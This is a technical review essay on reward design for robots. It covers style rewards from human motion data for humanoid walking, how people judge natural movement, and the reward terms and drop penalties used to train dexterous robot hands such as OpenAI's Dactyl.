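Suppose a person with 0.9-metre legs takes a 0.7-metre step, and software copies that step to a robot with 0.6-metre legs. Keeping the leg angles shortens the step to about 0.47 metres, while keeping the step length makes each leg swing about 36 degrees from vertical instead of 23. Both change the walk. Engineers may have a practical reason to choose one, such as a joint limit, but within those limits they have to decide what makes a walk recognisable.

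Retargeted clips often contain physically impossible movements. For *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the full-size humanoid Tiangong 3.0 to walk, run and get up after a fall. In 43 of their retargeted clips, parts of the robot went through the floor 29 percent of the time on average, and its joints exceeded their limits 13 percent of the time.

The team therefore had a simulated robot perform each clip and selected some of its performances as the new examples. The robot's tracking policy earned reward for staying close to the retargeted movement and lost reward for unwanted contacts, torque, joint acceleration, abrupt commands and joint-limit violations. The share of time spent penetrating the floor fell to 0.75 percent, and joint-limit violations fell to 0.06 percent. The movements also became about a third less jerky.

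Most of this refinement is engineering, because a robot can't walk with its foot below the floor. How smooth the motion should be depends more on the designer's taste. *ReLoco* uses the same weights for torque, acceleration and abrupt commands in this refinement and in the final training, so the hand-written preferences shape both the human examples and the policy that imitates them. If a performer stood up jerkily, some of that jerkiness would probably be removed before the discriminator received the clip.

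Refinement also seemed to help learning. After 20,000 rounds of training, the robot got up in about 95 percent of attempts with refined clips and 85 percent with the original ones, but the *ReLoco* team trained only one policy with each set.

### What the discriminator compares, and how much it counts

A discriminator can enforce only the aspects of style that its inputs contain. *AMP* gives it the speed and turning of the pelvis, the angle and speed of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. Choi and colleagues use 80 numbers of roughly this kind. Guo and colleagues use joint angles, joint speeds and the positions of the hands and feet, but leave out the speed of the body as a whole.

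None of these lists includes muscular effort or motor torque. This may explain why Choi and colleagues' robot copied the look of human walking better than its mechanics. With the style reward, its ankles supplied about 11 percent of the positive work done by the main leg joints, up from 5 percent. In people the ankles supply 40 to 50 percent, although the comparison isn't exact because human figures include energy that tendons store and return. A designer who wanted the energy efficiency of a human walk would have needed to add another reward term.

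The length of movement that the discriminator compares also matters. In *AMP* it receives two states a thirtieth of a second apart, so it has no direct information about rhythm over several steps. *ReLoco* uses ten frames, or about a fifth of a second. It also sorts the clips into walking and getting up, and uses the robot's posture to decide which set applies. This sorting reflects a human judgment that a person rising from the floor is a bad example for a walking robot. When the team pooled the clips and left out the posture information, the robot still got up well but missed its commanded velocity by 0.86 metres per second, compared with 0.13 in the full system.

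Published style weights can be misleading because the task and style rewards can have different maximums. Choi and colleagues give the task a weight of 0.9 and style a weight of 0.1. Before weighting, perfect tracking plus the small bonus for staying up comes to 2.15, while a perfect style score is 1. After weighting, the task can contribute about 19 times as much as style.

However, their software also multiplies the task terms by the length of a time step, 0.02 seconds, and their published formula for the style reward has no such factor. If the code leaves it out too, the task terms can contribute at most 0.039 per step and the style reward at most 0.1, which would make style the larger part of the reward. The robot with the style reward had more than twice the velocity error when following commands, which is consistent with a strong style reward but doesn't prove it.

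Escontrela and colleagues presented the dog clips as a replacement for a long list of hand-written terms, but humanoid designers in 2026 have mostly kept the list. Choi and colleagues use 14 hand-written terms besides the style reward, and *ReLoco* uses 20. One of *ReLoco*'s terms penalises the robot when its feet are less than 20 centimetres apart. People commonly walk with their feet closer together than that, so this term probably makes the robot's walk less like the recordings, though a wider stance is a sensible precaution for a robot of 64.5 kilograms.

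A style reward can also help a robot learn the task itself. With the task terms alone, Tiangong failed every attempt to get up, while the full system succeeded in 97 percent. The examples taught the robot one way to get up, much as shaping does, but other ways were possible. With HoST, a method that uses a temporary assisting force and limits on motion, the same simulated robot got up from random fallen positions in 99.9 percent of attempts, compared with 98.3 percent for *ReLoco* in that test. HoST was faster, taking 1.6 seconds on average compared with 2.0 for *ReLoco*, but it used 10.7 kilojoules of mechanical work compared with 3.1.

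### When the style is a message

In most of these systems, style is how the agent performs some other task. In *EMoG*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) want the walk itself to communicate a mood. They asked eight professional performers to walk in a happy, confident, sad, scared, shy or neutral manner, and kept 12,243 clips, or about six hours of movement. A network trained on these clips generates a walk for a chosen mood, intensity and speed. A separate policy, trained to follow target poses much as in *DeepMimic*, then performs the walk on a Unitree G1 robot. A language model can choose the mood from what a user types.

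The tracking reward uses the same formula for every mood. A sad walk and a happy one differ only in the poses the policy has to match. All of the information about emotion comes from the performers, the instructions they received and the researchers' choice of six labels.

Processing the motion capture data adds further judgments. Lu and colleagues discard gait cycles whose rhythm is unusual for their speed, which removes recording errors but might also remove some of the more expressive walks. They also penalise differences between left and right, which would be a poor choice for producing a swagger. They measure intensity by a classifier's confidence in the mood label, so a "very sad" walk is one that the classifier can easily distinguish from the other acted moods. They acknowledge that this scale does not come from human ratings.

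This makes it hard to separate the task from the preference. Drooping shoulders are a matter of style when the task is only to cross a room, but a designer can't leave them out when the task is to look sad. Designers could still disagree about what a sad robot should look like. Performers from another theatrical tradition might hold the body differently, and the researchers say that eight actors don't establish how people everywhere would interpret these walks. By the definition used here, the choice of performers still encodes a preference, even when the emotion is the task.

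The physical robot may also convey the style less clearly, since viewers identified directly retargeted performances 77 percent of the time, but only 65 percent after a simulated robot had carried them out. The policy can follow its targets well enough to stay upright but still lose some of the small differences that make a walk look shy.

### Where hand design ends and human data begins

The default-pose penalties described earlier contain a posture that an engineer specified. The Tyrannosaurus in *DeepMimic* followed a sequence of postures made by an animator. Both are hand-designed, because someone chose the values. A motion-capture clip instead contains measurements of how a particular person moved, including habits that neither the performer nor the engineer chose.

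A style reward therefore counts as human data when measurements of people replace values that a designer made up, even if the rest of the reward stays hand-written. In tracking, the designer writes the formula and the measurements supply its targets. In AMP, the measurements also shape the scoring function. The A1's dog clips contain no human movement, but people chose the animal, the gaits and the 4.5 seconds to use.

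Motion data that came from people still carries human style after later processing. *ReLoco*'s final examples are recordings of a simulated robot, but the robot made them by copying people. The human influence can also be hard to see when human data appear in only part of the training. In *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework*, Wang, Mungai and colleagues train one humanoid policy on two kinds of task. In one, the robot earns reward for matching recorded human movement. In the other, it earns reward only for reaching random targets, moving smoothly and safely, and staying upright. The policy never receives the recordings as input, and the robot does not need them after training. It still walks, jumps and climbs onto boxes in a human-like way when pursuing new targets. An engineer who read only the reward for reaching targets would wrongly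 conclude that the robot had learned without human data.

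## What "natural" movement means and how people judge it

Rudin and colleagues penalise abrupt commands so that the motion is natural, Tang and colleagues label two of their penalties "natural motion", and Figure wants its robot to walk naturally. They may not all mean the same thing by "natural". A movement can be natural because it looks right to people watching, matches measurements of human movement, or uses little energy.

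These three don't always go together, so a designer can't reward whichever is easiest to measure and count on getting the others. The zombie walk in *AMP* came from a human performer, though few viewers would call it a natural way to move. A robot on wheels can save energy without moving like any animal.

### What viewers prefer

Chaikovskaya, Minashina and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation in the Humanoid Robot*, trained a simulated 65-kilogram humanoid with three different rewards. They showed a video of each gait to 51 people aged 16 to 70, most of whom had never worked with walking robots. The viewers rated from 1 to 5 how natural the gait looked and how well the legs and upper body moved together.

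| Reward used in training | Naturalness | Coordination | Cost of transport | Recovered from a straight push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying reference movements only | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.59 | 25% |
| Copying plus hand-written terms | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.54 | 29% |
| Hand-written terms only | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.91 | 58% |

The ratings may be averages rather than medians, as the paper calls them, because the median of 51 whole-number scores would be a whole number. Either way, viewers clearly liked the gait without reference movements least. It also used the most energy, although it stayed upright best when pushed. Of the other two gaits, the one that looked more natural used slightly more energy.

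An optimisation program generated the reference movements, so viewers can find a gait natural even if it isn't copied from recorded movement. The experiment can't show exactly what they disliked about the lowest-rated gait, because its reward lacked the copying term and also had a penalty on abrupt commands one-sixth as strong as the mixed reward's.

*AMP* and similar methods change the reward to get better-looking movement. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) keeps the task reward the same and compares two learning methods, which is another way to test whether reward and appearance agree. One method, TD-MPC2, learned each task from scratch. The other, Puppeteer, first learned to follow 836 motion-capture clips, and then a second network learned which movements to command. In five of the eight tasks, the reward was proportional to forward speed.

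Forty-six students compared pairs of clips, each about ten seconds long. About 96 percent of their responses rated Puppeteer as more natural than TD-MPC2, 4 percent rated the two as equal, and none favoured TD-MPC2. Yet the task reward barely reflected this difference. The learning curves show similar returns for the two methods on seven of the eight tasks, and on the stairs TD-MPC2 earned the higher return because it "rolled" up them faster than Puppeteer walked.

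The two methods differ in structure as well as in their use of human recordings, so the votes don't isolate the effect of the recordings. TD-MPC2's training also ended an attempt whenever anything but a foot touched the floor, and without that rule its behaviour became even less realistic.

*Demonstration-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning of Control Policies for Dexterous Human-Robot Interaction* (Christen, Stevšić and Hilliges, 2019) came closer to an ablation of a single reward component. The researchers trained a simulated robot hand to shake hands, clap hands and touch fingertips with another hand. Every policy earned reward for reaching a final pose taken from motion capture, and some also earned an imitation reward for following the recorded path to that pose. The researchers then showed 116 people 11 pairs of videos. Each pair compared movement trained with and without the imitation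 reward, from the same starting position and in random left-right order. A score of 2 means that the imitation version looked much more natural, and −2 means that the other version did.

| Interaction | Preferred imitation | No difference | Preferred no imitation | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand clap | 94% | 3% | 2% | 1.44 |
| Handshake | 54% | 15% | 31% | 0.26 |
| Finger touch | 25% | 54% | 21% | 0.07 |
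| Hand clap, jerky imitation | 79% | 13% | 8% | 1.00 |
| Handshake, jerky imitation | 21% | 13% | 66% | −0.64 |

The imitation reward made little difference to how often the hand succeeded, so for the clap it conveyed little besides a preference about appearance. A clap has a recognisable wind-up, which the hand skips if it takes the most direct path. A fingertip touch has no such distinctive feature, and most viewers saw no difference.

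The jerky examples occurred when the hand started far from any recorded pose. In those cases, viewers preferred the smoother handshake to the one trained on human movement, but still preferred the clap with the wind-up. People seem to want both smoothness and a familiar human pattern, and how they weigh the two depends on the action.

### How the question and the video change the answer

Viewers' answers can change with the wording of the question. In *Learning Physics-Based Full-Body Human Reaching and Grasping from Brief Walking References* (2025), Li, Lin and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to compare simulated characters that walk to a table and pick something up. One policy had learned from recordings of walking plus computer-generated reaching movements, and another from recordings of both walking and reaching. In simple scenes, 38 percent of the volunteers preferred the policy trained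 on reaching recordings when asked about overall quality, but 55 percent preferred it when asked about evident problems such as shuffling or stumbling.

The same experiment included a policy trained without any examples. It grasped the object in 96.6 percent of attempts but almost never reached its final goal without losing its balance. No volunteer preferred it for overall quality, but they may have been judging its failures as much as its style, so this is not another clear example of a successful policy that people disliked for how it moved.

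*Assessing Similarity Measures for the Evaluation of Human-Robot Motion Correspondence* (2024) also found that ratings depended on the question, in this case for a robot arm that imitated a dancer. One learning method scored about 0.75 points below a simpler one on smoothness and balance. The gap was smallest on questions about general motion quality and resemblance to the human's movement.

How people judge a movement also depends on the body performing it. *A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover* (2018) changed the rule that generated a robot's arm movements and asked viewers how much difference they saw. The average answer was 4.3 for an industrial arm and 1.6 for a humanoid. *Reality Check* (2026) tested gestures on several animated figures and found that the figure affected how far apart viewers rated different kinds of motion, though the motion itself had a much larger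 effect.

To remove the influence of appearance, *Towards Motion Turing Test* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) transferred every movement to the same computer model of a human body before 30 people rated it. The 1,000 sequences come from 11 humanoid models and 10 people. This is a good way to judge movement alone, but it may not predict how people will react to the actual robot. *I-Robot* says ordinary clothing is often enough to make a modern humanoid look like a person, so the paper tries to tell the two apart from their poses.

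Judgments may also depend on who is watching. Of the 51 viewers in Chaikovskaya and colleagues' study, 19 had experience in a field related to human anatomy, and a physiotherapist might notice a stiff ankle that a student would miss. Viewers of a simulated robot also can't hear how hard its feet would hit a real floor.

### Measuring the distance from human walking

Researchers can use biomechanics to compare robots with people without asking viewers to judge the movement. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a Unitree G1 with 22 adults at 28 speeds between 0.5 and 1.85 metres per second. The robot used Unitree's own controller, trained with reinforcement learning and imitation.

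The G1's hip and knee angles rose and fell much as a person's do, with correlations typically above 0.8. The torque and power at its joints matched less well. At every speed, its knees did much more of the work of driving the body than human knees do, and its ankles did much less.

The robot also divided the work less evenly between its left and right legs than people did. On an index of work asymmetry, where 0 means that both legs do equal work, the G1 scored 3.37 at 0.5 metres per second and people scored 0.31. At 1.5 metres per second, the scores were 0.25 and 0.14. A demonstration at a brisk pace would therefore make the robot's walking seem more human than it is at slow speeds.

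The agreement in joint angles is weaker than it sounds because correlation compares the shape of two curves but ignores their size. A knee that bent half as far as a human knee, at the same moments, would still score 1. The people also walked on a treadmill, while the robot walked on the floor because it tended to drift sideways. Feng and colleagues show that similar joint angles can hide different mechanics. They also describe modern humanoid gaits as visually human-like, but they did not ask any viewers, so their study doesn't test whether people notice the different mechanics.

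Measuring naturalness still involves human judgment. Feng and colleagues score how closely the robot's joints follow a person's by weighting similarity in angle at 0.5, torque at 0.3 and power at 0.2. They give angles the most weight partly because angle measurements are the most repeatable. Someone who cared mainly about energy could reasonably reverse the order.

The score is also based on the assumption that a robot should walk like a person. Human ankles store and release energy in tendons, which the G1's rigid ankles cannot do. Feng and colleagues suggest that driving the body with the knees may work as a way to stay stable without high ankle power. If so, a more human division of work between knees and ankles might make the G1 walk worse unless somebody also redesigned its feet.

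### Atlas with and without human recordings

*HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared three controllers on Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot. The first was a policy that learned from about three hours of recorded human movement, then practised following commands in half of its simulations and matching the recordings in the other half. The second was a policy that learned from hand-written rewards alone. The third was the company's own controller, which plans each footstep and uses a model of the robot to carry out the plan.

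When Atlas walked forwards, the policy trained on recordings of human movement made it swing its arms in time with its legs, straighten its knees, land on its heels and roll onto its toes. The company's controller kept the arms almost still. Under the policy trained without recordings, Atlas coordinated its arms and legs less well and rolled less from heel to toe. In simulation, however, the two learned policies followed most commands with similar accuracy, and the one trained without recordings usually reached high speeds sooner, so Atlas evidently doesn't need a human-looking gait to follow commands.

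Zhang and colleagues made this comparison by eye, without having a panel of viewers rate the gaits. They also used closeness to the recordings as a stand-in for style, and found that a simulated G1's joints differed from the recorded poses by an average of 0.055 radians, or about 3 degrees. They compared that figure with the 0.033 radians achieved by a policy that could see the recorded poses, but not with results from the two rival controllers on Atlas.

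The lack of human data may not be the only reason for the rival policy's flatter steps. Its reward, as described for the G1, includes a term that encourages the feet to stay flat, which would discourage rolling from heel to toe. The same reward has two terms meant to produce "a natural leg swing", one for longer steps and one for lifting the foot up to 15 centimetres. The designers tried to specify part of a natural walk, but the flat-foot term probably made the walk less natural.

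A further experiment gives better evidence of what the recordings add. The researchers continued training the policy that had learned from people, varying the share of simulations devoted to matching the recordings. With no such simulations, the robot's torso wiggled and its arms swung unnaturally, even though the reward still penalised abrupt commands, torque and sliding feet. When all the simulations were devoted to matching, the robot fell when told to step sideways. Between these extremes, a larger share generally kept the gait closer to the recordings but made the robot follow commands less accurately.

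### Does a human-looking walk save energy?

People walk economically, but a robot that copies them does not always save energy. *GaitSpan* (2026) found that, on the G1, a policy trained with AMP's style reward had a natural-looking posture but used more energy over most of the speed range than a policy that developed its gaits from the robot's own walking. The AMP policy also changed its gait only slightly as it sped up. One reason copying people may not help, according to Chaikovskaya and colleagues, is that humanoid robots usually have a lower centre of mass, so the best gait for a person is not the best one for a robot.

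Robots trained to match the same human clips can still differ in energy use. Choi and colleagues tested, on the physical robot, their two G1 policies trained with a style reward. When walking sideways, the one also trained with temporary energy-saving aids used 17.0 percent less energy than the other. They tested only one policy of each kind, over a few stretches of walking.

Saving energy can, however, produce some human features. *ECO* reports that a limit on energy use led a small humanoid to walk with straighter knees, though no term directly encouraged this. Training also limited how the feet moved and how fast they touched the ground, so the energy limit may not be the only cause. Saving energy and looking natural seem to overlap, but only partly. A very wasteful gait usually looks wrong, while two gaits that look equally human can use quite different amounts of energy.

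### Which kind of natural do reward terms serve?

Penalties on energy and torque mainly save energy and protect the hardware. They also make a robot look better by discouraging the stamping and vibrating gaits described earlier, but they don't seem to be enough to make it look human. Chaikovskaya and colleagues' lowest-rated gait was trained with a torque penalty, as was the Atlas policy that used no recordings.

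Smoothness penalties come closer to what viewers want, as the votes on the jerky handshakes suggest, but they can't produce a pattern such as the wind-up before a clap. Terms for posture and step length can, but the designer chooses the pattern. Rudin and colleagues, for example, rewarded longer steps because they themselves thought longer steps looked better.

Style rewards encourage agents to move in ways that resemble measured movement, but usually only in what is visible. A walk can therefore score well even if the knees do mechanical work that the ankles would normally do.

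None of these terms uses ratings from viewers. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* collects people's judgments of generated human motion and trains a model to predict them, on the grounds that the usual measures of quality don't agree well with what people see. A robot designer who used such a model as a reward term would be training directly for what viewers find natural, and the reward would contain human data.

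## Rewards for handling objects, from Dactyl onward

It is easier to check whether a robot hand has turned a block to the right orientation than to judge a walk, which people assess partly by how it looks. A reward for handling objects can therefore be very short. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes OpenAI's Dactyl, which learned from a reward with only three terms, none of which involves the fingers.

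Dactyl controls a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints, which holds a block on its upturned palm. The software picks a target orientation at random. When the block comes within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the software picks another. At every step of 80 milliseconds the policy receives

reward = (d_t − d_{t+1}) + 5 if the block reaches the target − 20 if the hand drops the block

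where d_t is the angle between the block and its target before the step, in radians, and d_{t+1} is the angle after it. A training attempt ends when the hand has reached 50 targets in a row, when it drops the block, or when 8 seconds pass without success on the current target.

The policy trained entirely in simulation. In ten trials on the physical hand, it reached a median of 13 targets in a row and all 50 in the best trial.

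### Is the progress term harmless shaping?

Over one target, the progress rewards add up to the total angle gained:

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_{T−1} − d_T) = d₀ − d_T

If the target is half a turn away, the starting angle d₀ is π, or about 3.14 radians. The hand reaches the target when the angle falls to 0.4, so it earns about 2.74 for progress, whatever route the block takes. Turning the block back loses exactly the reward earned by turning it forward, so the hand can't build up reward by rocking the block back and forth.

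This reward is close to potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, with minus the angle as the potential. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998, so the exact form would be d_t − 0.998 × d_{t+1}. Their version subtracts an extra 0.002 × d_{t+1}, at most about 0.006 per step, which slightly penalises leaving the block far from its target.

The end of the attempt matters more, because exact shaping returns the potential to zero there. Every attempt from the same starting angle would then get the same total from shaping, even if the block never moved. Dactyl instead keeps the reward for its progress. Reaching the last target from half a turn away is therefore worth 7.74 more than holding still, compared with only 5 more under exact shaping. The progress term helps the hand learn, but it also raises the value of success relative to the penalty for a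 drop.

### How much risk the reward favours

Suppose the hand has reached 49 targets and the last is half a turn away. If it holds still until time runs out, it earns nothing. If it tries to turn the block and has a probability p of dropping it, trying is better on average when

(1 − p) × 7.74 − 20 × p > 0

This holds when p is below 7.74/27.74, or about 28 percent. If the hand turned the block exactly to its target, success would be worth 8.14 and the limit would be 29 percent. The calculation ignores discounting and any progress the hand makes before a drop. With exact shaping, the limit would be 20 percent.

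A perfect learner would therefore attempt a turn that drops the block one time in four. That seems reasonable for a block in a laboratory, but few people would accept it for a full cup of coffee. The mechanics of the hand don't determine the penalty of 20, and a designer with more fragile objects in mind would have chosen a larger one.

Dropping the block ends the attempt, so it loses more reward when more targets remain. Suppose that every target is half a turn away and takes four seconds, and that the hand never drops the block later on. After discounting, the 49 targets that follow the first are worth about 73. Dropping the block on the first target then loses about 101, made up of the 73 for later targets, 7.74 for the current target and the penalty of 20. The penalty written into the reward function is only a fifth of that loss. If the simulator put the block back in the hand and carried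 on, a drop would lose roughly 28.

But running out of time also ends the attempt, so a hand that holds still on the first target loses the same 73. If holding still is the only alternative, the hand should try to reach the target even when it is much more likely than not to drop the block.

| Penalty for a drop | Highest drop risk worth taking, last target | Highest drop risk worth taking, first of 50 targets |
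|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 94% |
| 20 (Dactyl) | 28% | 80% |
| 100 | 7% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 7% |

The rules for ending an attempt thus also encode preferences. The drop rule favours the safer of two equally quick ways to turn the block, because each extra percentage point of drop risk lowers the expected reward by about 1.0 on the first target and 0.28 on the last. The time limit discourages giving up. A designer who would rather the hand stop than risk a drop could keep all three reward terms and let the attempt continue after a time-out.

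These figures are for the policy that maximises the reward, and the trained hand may be more or less cautious. Andrychowicz and colleagues ran ablations on their randomised simulations and the policy's memory but not on the drop penalty, so there is no direct evidence of how much the penalty of 20 affected the hand's behaviour.

### Preferences outside the reward

Dactyl's reward has no term for squeezing the block gently, running the motors quietly, limiting wear on the tendons or using particular fingers. Speed matters only through the discount factor and the time limit. Someone who wanted the hand to turn ripe peaches would have to add a penalty on force, and might also want one on sudden movements.

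Andrychowicz and colleagues cared about wear, since broken hardware was one of their main difficulties, and they dealt with it by limiting what the policy could do. They smoothed its commands with a running average because abrupt changes could harm the robot. The joint that tilts the wrist up and down broke most often, and the hand usually dropped the block while tilting the wrist downwards, so they trained another policy with that joint locked.

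On the physical hand, the policy with the locked wrist reached a median of 28.5 targets, versus 13 for the original policy. The researchers also thought it handled the block more deliberately. Each figure comes from only ten trials, and repairs changed the hand between experiments. Still, locking one joint may have changed the style of handling as much as a new reward term would have.

### Human grasps without human examples

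The trained hand used many human grasps, including a pinch between two fingertips and a tripod grip. It also pivoted the block between two fingers, usually using their end segments, as adults do, whereas young children tend to use the segments nearer the palm. Andrychowicz and colleagues stress that they used no human demonstrations and "do not encode any prior into the reward function".

This is convincing as a claim about grasps. No term rewards a tripod grip, and the hand departed from human habits where its mechanics differed from those of a human hand. For precise grips, it tended to use the little finger rather than the index or middle finger, probably because the Shadow Hand's little finger has an extra joint. Rewarding human-looking grips would probably have made the hand use its index finger more.

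However, the hand itself is modelled on a human one. It has five fingers, including a thumb that can press against the others, so many of the stable ways to hold a block will be ones that people also use. In *Aero Hand Open*, Wang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) present a much simpler five-fingered hand with only seven motors. They could pose it in all 33 grasps of a standard catalogue of human grasp types, which they credit to the thumb's range of movement. This doesn't show which grasps a human-shaped hand will learn to use. A better test would be to use Dactyl's reward to train a hand of a very different shape, perhaps one with three evenly spaced fingers.

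The phrase "any prior" is also too broad, because the reward reflects the designers' views about risk and precision, though not about fingers. It counts a block that is 20 degrees off as correctly positioned. A designer who wanted the hand to fit the block into a slot would have set a smaller tolerance.

### The same three terms for a Rubik's Cube

A year later, OpenAI trained the same model of hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) kept the reward for progress towards the goal, the reward of 5 for reaching it and the penalty of 20 for a drop, but progress now also included the angles of the cube's faces.

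The researchers chose the hand's method of solving the cube when they defined its goals. An existing program works out the sequence of moves. They had found the top face far easier to turn than any other, so the hand turns only that face and flips the whole cube to bring another face up. A person usually turns the side faces directly. The reward doesn't include these choices and treats each flip or quarter turn as just another goal.

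The time limit for each goal also changed, to 800 steps with the cube and 400 with the plain block. If a training step was still 80 milliseconds, that is 64 and 32 seconds, compared with 8 seconds in 2018. The hand could work more slowly without losing the rest of its attempt, although the weights of the three reward terms were unchanged.

Akkaya and colleagues again dealt with wear on the robot outside the reward. They fitted a larger pulley at the wrist, which made its tendon last more than three times as long, and set limits on motor torque by hand. Dactyl's short reward therefore depended on a good deal of engineering to protect the robot.

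### Adding terms for contact, posture and effort

Many later teams put more of their preferences into the reward. In *Rotating without Seeing*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained a four-fingered, 16-joint Allegro Hand to keep turning an object using touch alone. Their reward has six terms. One rewards rotation, and another rewards keeping the fingertips close to the object so that they interact with it. The others penalise drops, fast movement of the object, torque, and mechanical work by the motors.

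The team give engineering reasons for most of these. The penalty on the object's speed makes the rotation stable and helps transfer to the physical hand, and the penalty on work makes the fingers move more smoothly. When they rewarded the simulator's noisy measure of spinning speed, the object often just vibrated around one position. They got consistent rotation by measuring how far the object had turned between steps.

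Yin and colleagues also end an attempt if the object moves too far from the centre of the palm or its main axis tilts too far. They do this to speed up learning, but the rule also favours a particular way of handling objects. A hand trained this way cannot learn to roll an object out along its fingers and bring it back, even if that would work.

In *AnyRotate*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) also used an Allegro Hand, but wanted it to turn objects with the palm facing in any direction. Their reward gives a bonus when at least two fingertips touch the object and, according to their description, penalises contact with any other part of the hand. (The formula as printed would apply the penalty at every step, so it probably contains a mistake.) Yin and colleagues have no such penalty and let objects rest on the palm.

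Much of this difference in how to hold objects comes from the hardware rather than from taste. Yang and colleagues' touch sensors are on the fingertips, while Yin and colleagues also put sensors on the palm and the other finger segments. A hand with sensors only on its fingertips loses information when the object touches any other part of it. It would also struggle to rest an object on its palm when the palm faces the floor.

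Yang and colleagues' penalty for leaving a chosen grasp posture seems more like a preference. They include it, along with penalties on torque, work and fast spinning, partly to make the hand's behaviour look natural and partly to help sim-to-real transfer. If each of the 16 joints is 0.2 radians from the chosen grasp, the posture penalty is 0.4 per step, while the term for turning the object adds at most 0.125. The reward also includes a bonus of 10 each time the object reaches one of a series of intermediate targets, which helps make turning worthwhile.

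Yang and colleagues found that the contact and stability terms could stop the hand from learning, because it would just hold the object still. They therefore leave these terms out until the hand reaches an average of one target per attempt, then raise them to full strength as the average grows to two. This lets the hand learn to turn the object in any way that works before it learns to do so in the preferred way.

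Their penalty of 50 for ending an attempt applies both when the hand drops the object and when the axis of rotation tilts more than 45 degrees from the commanded one. Penalizing such a tilt as heavily as a drop might be sensible for a hand turning a screwdriver, but it would be needlessly strict for a hand showing all sides of an apple to a camera.

### Leaving out the drop penalty

Pitz, Röstel and colleagues (2023) went the other way in *Dextrous Tactile In-Hand Manipulation Using a Modular Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Their four-fingered DLR-Hand II holds a cube from above and turns it to any of 24 orientations without cameras. Training began with a reward that included explicit terms for success and for drops. In a later stage, they replaced it with

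reward = progress in turning, up to a maximum per step − movement of the cube away from its central position

with a weight on each part. They argue that the separate terms are unnecessary, because the progress reward already makes success attractive and a falling cube moves away from the centre. A drop still ends the attempt, so the hand also loses the chance to earn more. The designers' dislike of drops hasn't gone away, but it now takes effect through the position term and the ending rule.

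The cap on the progress reward adds a preference for steadiness. A very fast turn earns no more than a moderately fast one, while a turn in the wrong direction receives the full penalty. Pitz and colleagues introduced the cap so that the policy would do reasonably well across all the randomised simulations instead of very well in a few.

In simulation, the success rate rose from 68 to 99 percent after the reward changed, when the policy was given the cube's position with some noise. This shows that a hand can finish its training without an explicit drop penalty and still rarely fail. It doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty, because the researchers also trained the policy for longer and slowed the hand's responses.

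Whether ending the episode after a drop can replace a penalty depends on the discount factor. Wang and colleagues' reward for turning a cube on the Aero Hand combines rotation speed, a penalty for a fall and a penalty on abrupt commands. A fall subtracts 5 points, as much as the hand earns by turning the cube about four-fifths of a full turn. With 20 steps a second and a discount factor of 0.97, reward more than a few seconds away hardly counts. At the speed the policy reached in simulation, the discounted reward for all future rotation is only about 0.85 points. The explicit penalty therefore makes up most of what the policy loses by dropping the cube, whereas for Dactyl's first target most of the loss was future reward.

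Wang and colleagues set their software's reward terms for posture, torque and energy to zero. The policy still kept the cube turning on the physical hand, at roughly one turn every 55 seconds, so these terms aren't necessary for this task. But the designers did influence posture, because the policy can only adjust the hand around a grasp that they chose, within about three quarters of each finger cable's range. They say the remaining penalty, on abrupt commands, is there because the motors have limited speed and the policy needs to transfer smoothly.

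### Asking people which movement looks human

Before Dactyl, researchers already suspected that hands trained by reward alone would move strangely. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated five-fingered hand to open a door, use a hammer, move a ball and reposition a pen. Training with reward alone could solve these tasks, but it took a lot of manual reward shaping and led to "idiosyncratic strategies" that failed easily when conditions changed.

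The researchers then collected 25 demonstrations for each task, most of them from people wearing a sensor glove in virtual reality. The pen demonstrations came from a previously trained policy, because people found the task hard without a sense of touch. The new policies first copied the demonstrations and then continued with reinforcement learning, while an extra training term kept them close to the examples. They learned much faster, moved the hand more like a person would and coped better with changes.

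In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), Ding, Chen and colleagues used human judgments instead of demonstrations to train simulated Shadow Hands on two-handed tasks such as opening a bottle, throwing and catching. Five people watched pairs of videos and chose the more human-like movement, or said they weren't sure. A network learned to predict these choices, and the researchers added its output to the ordinary task reward. They repeated the process four times, with 1,000 comparisons in each round.

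| Tasks | Preferred the new policy | Preferred the original | Not sure | Success rate, new | Success rate, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to collect judgments | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% | 47% | 55% |
| New tasks | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% | 47% | 48% |

When the viewers had a preference, they usually chose the new policy, so the added term captured some of what they liked. But they saw no clear difference in at least half of the comparisons. The same five people provided the training judgments and the final ratings, so it is hard to know whether others would agree. The new policies also succeeded less often on the training tasks.

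The network receives only the hand's joint positions and commands over about a third of a second, with no information about the object. If viewers preferred a movement because the hand caught an egg gently, the network could learn that preference only from how the fingers moved. It is better suited to correcting twisted or overstretched fingers, which was Ding and colleagues' main aim.

The researchers also tried to get human-like movement with hand-written penalties on torque and energy. On four tasks, average success was 45 percent with these penalties, 69 percent with the learned term and 71 percent with the original reward. Success fell most on the bottle task, from 63 percent to zero. Smaller penalties might have reduced success less, and the researchers acknowledge that the weights are hard to tune. The result still suggests that penalizing effort is a poor substitute for people's judgments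 here, since opening a bottle takes some force.

### Human postures without a new reward term

Human data can also affect how a hand learns without changing the reward. During training, a policy's random variations usually move each joint independently, so several fingers rarely close at the same time. *EigenDEXplore* (Gupta, Lum and colleagues, October 2026) makes such coordinated movements more common.

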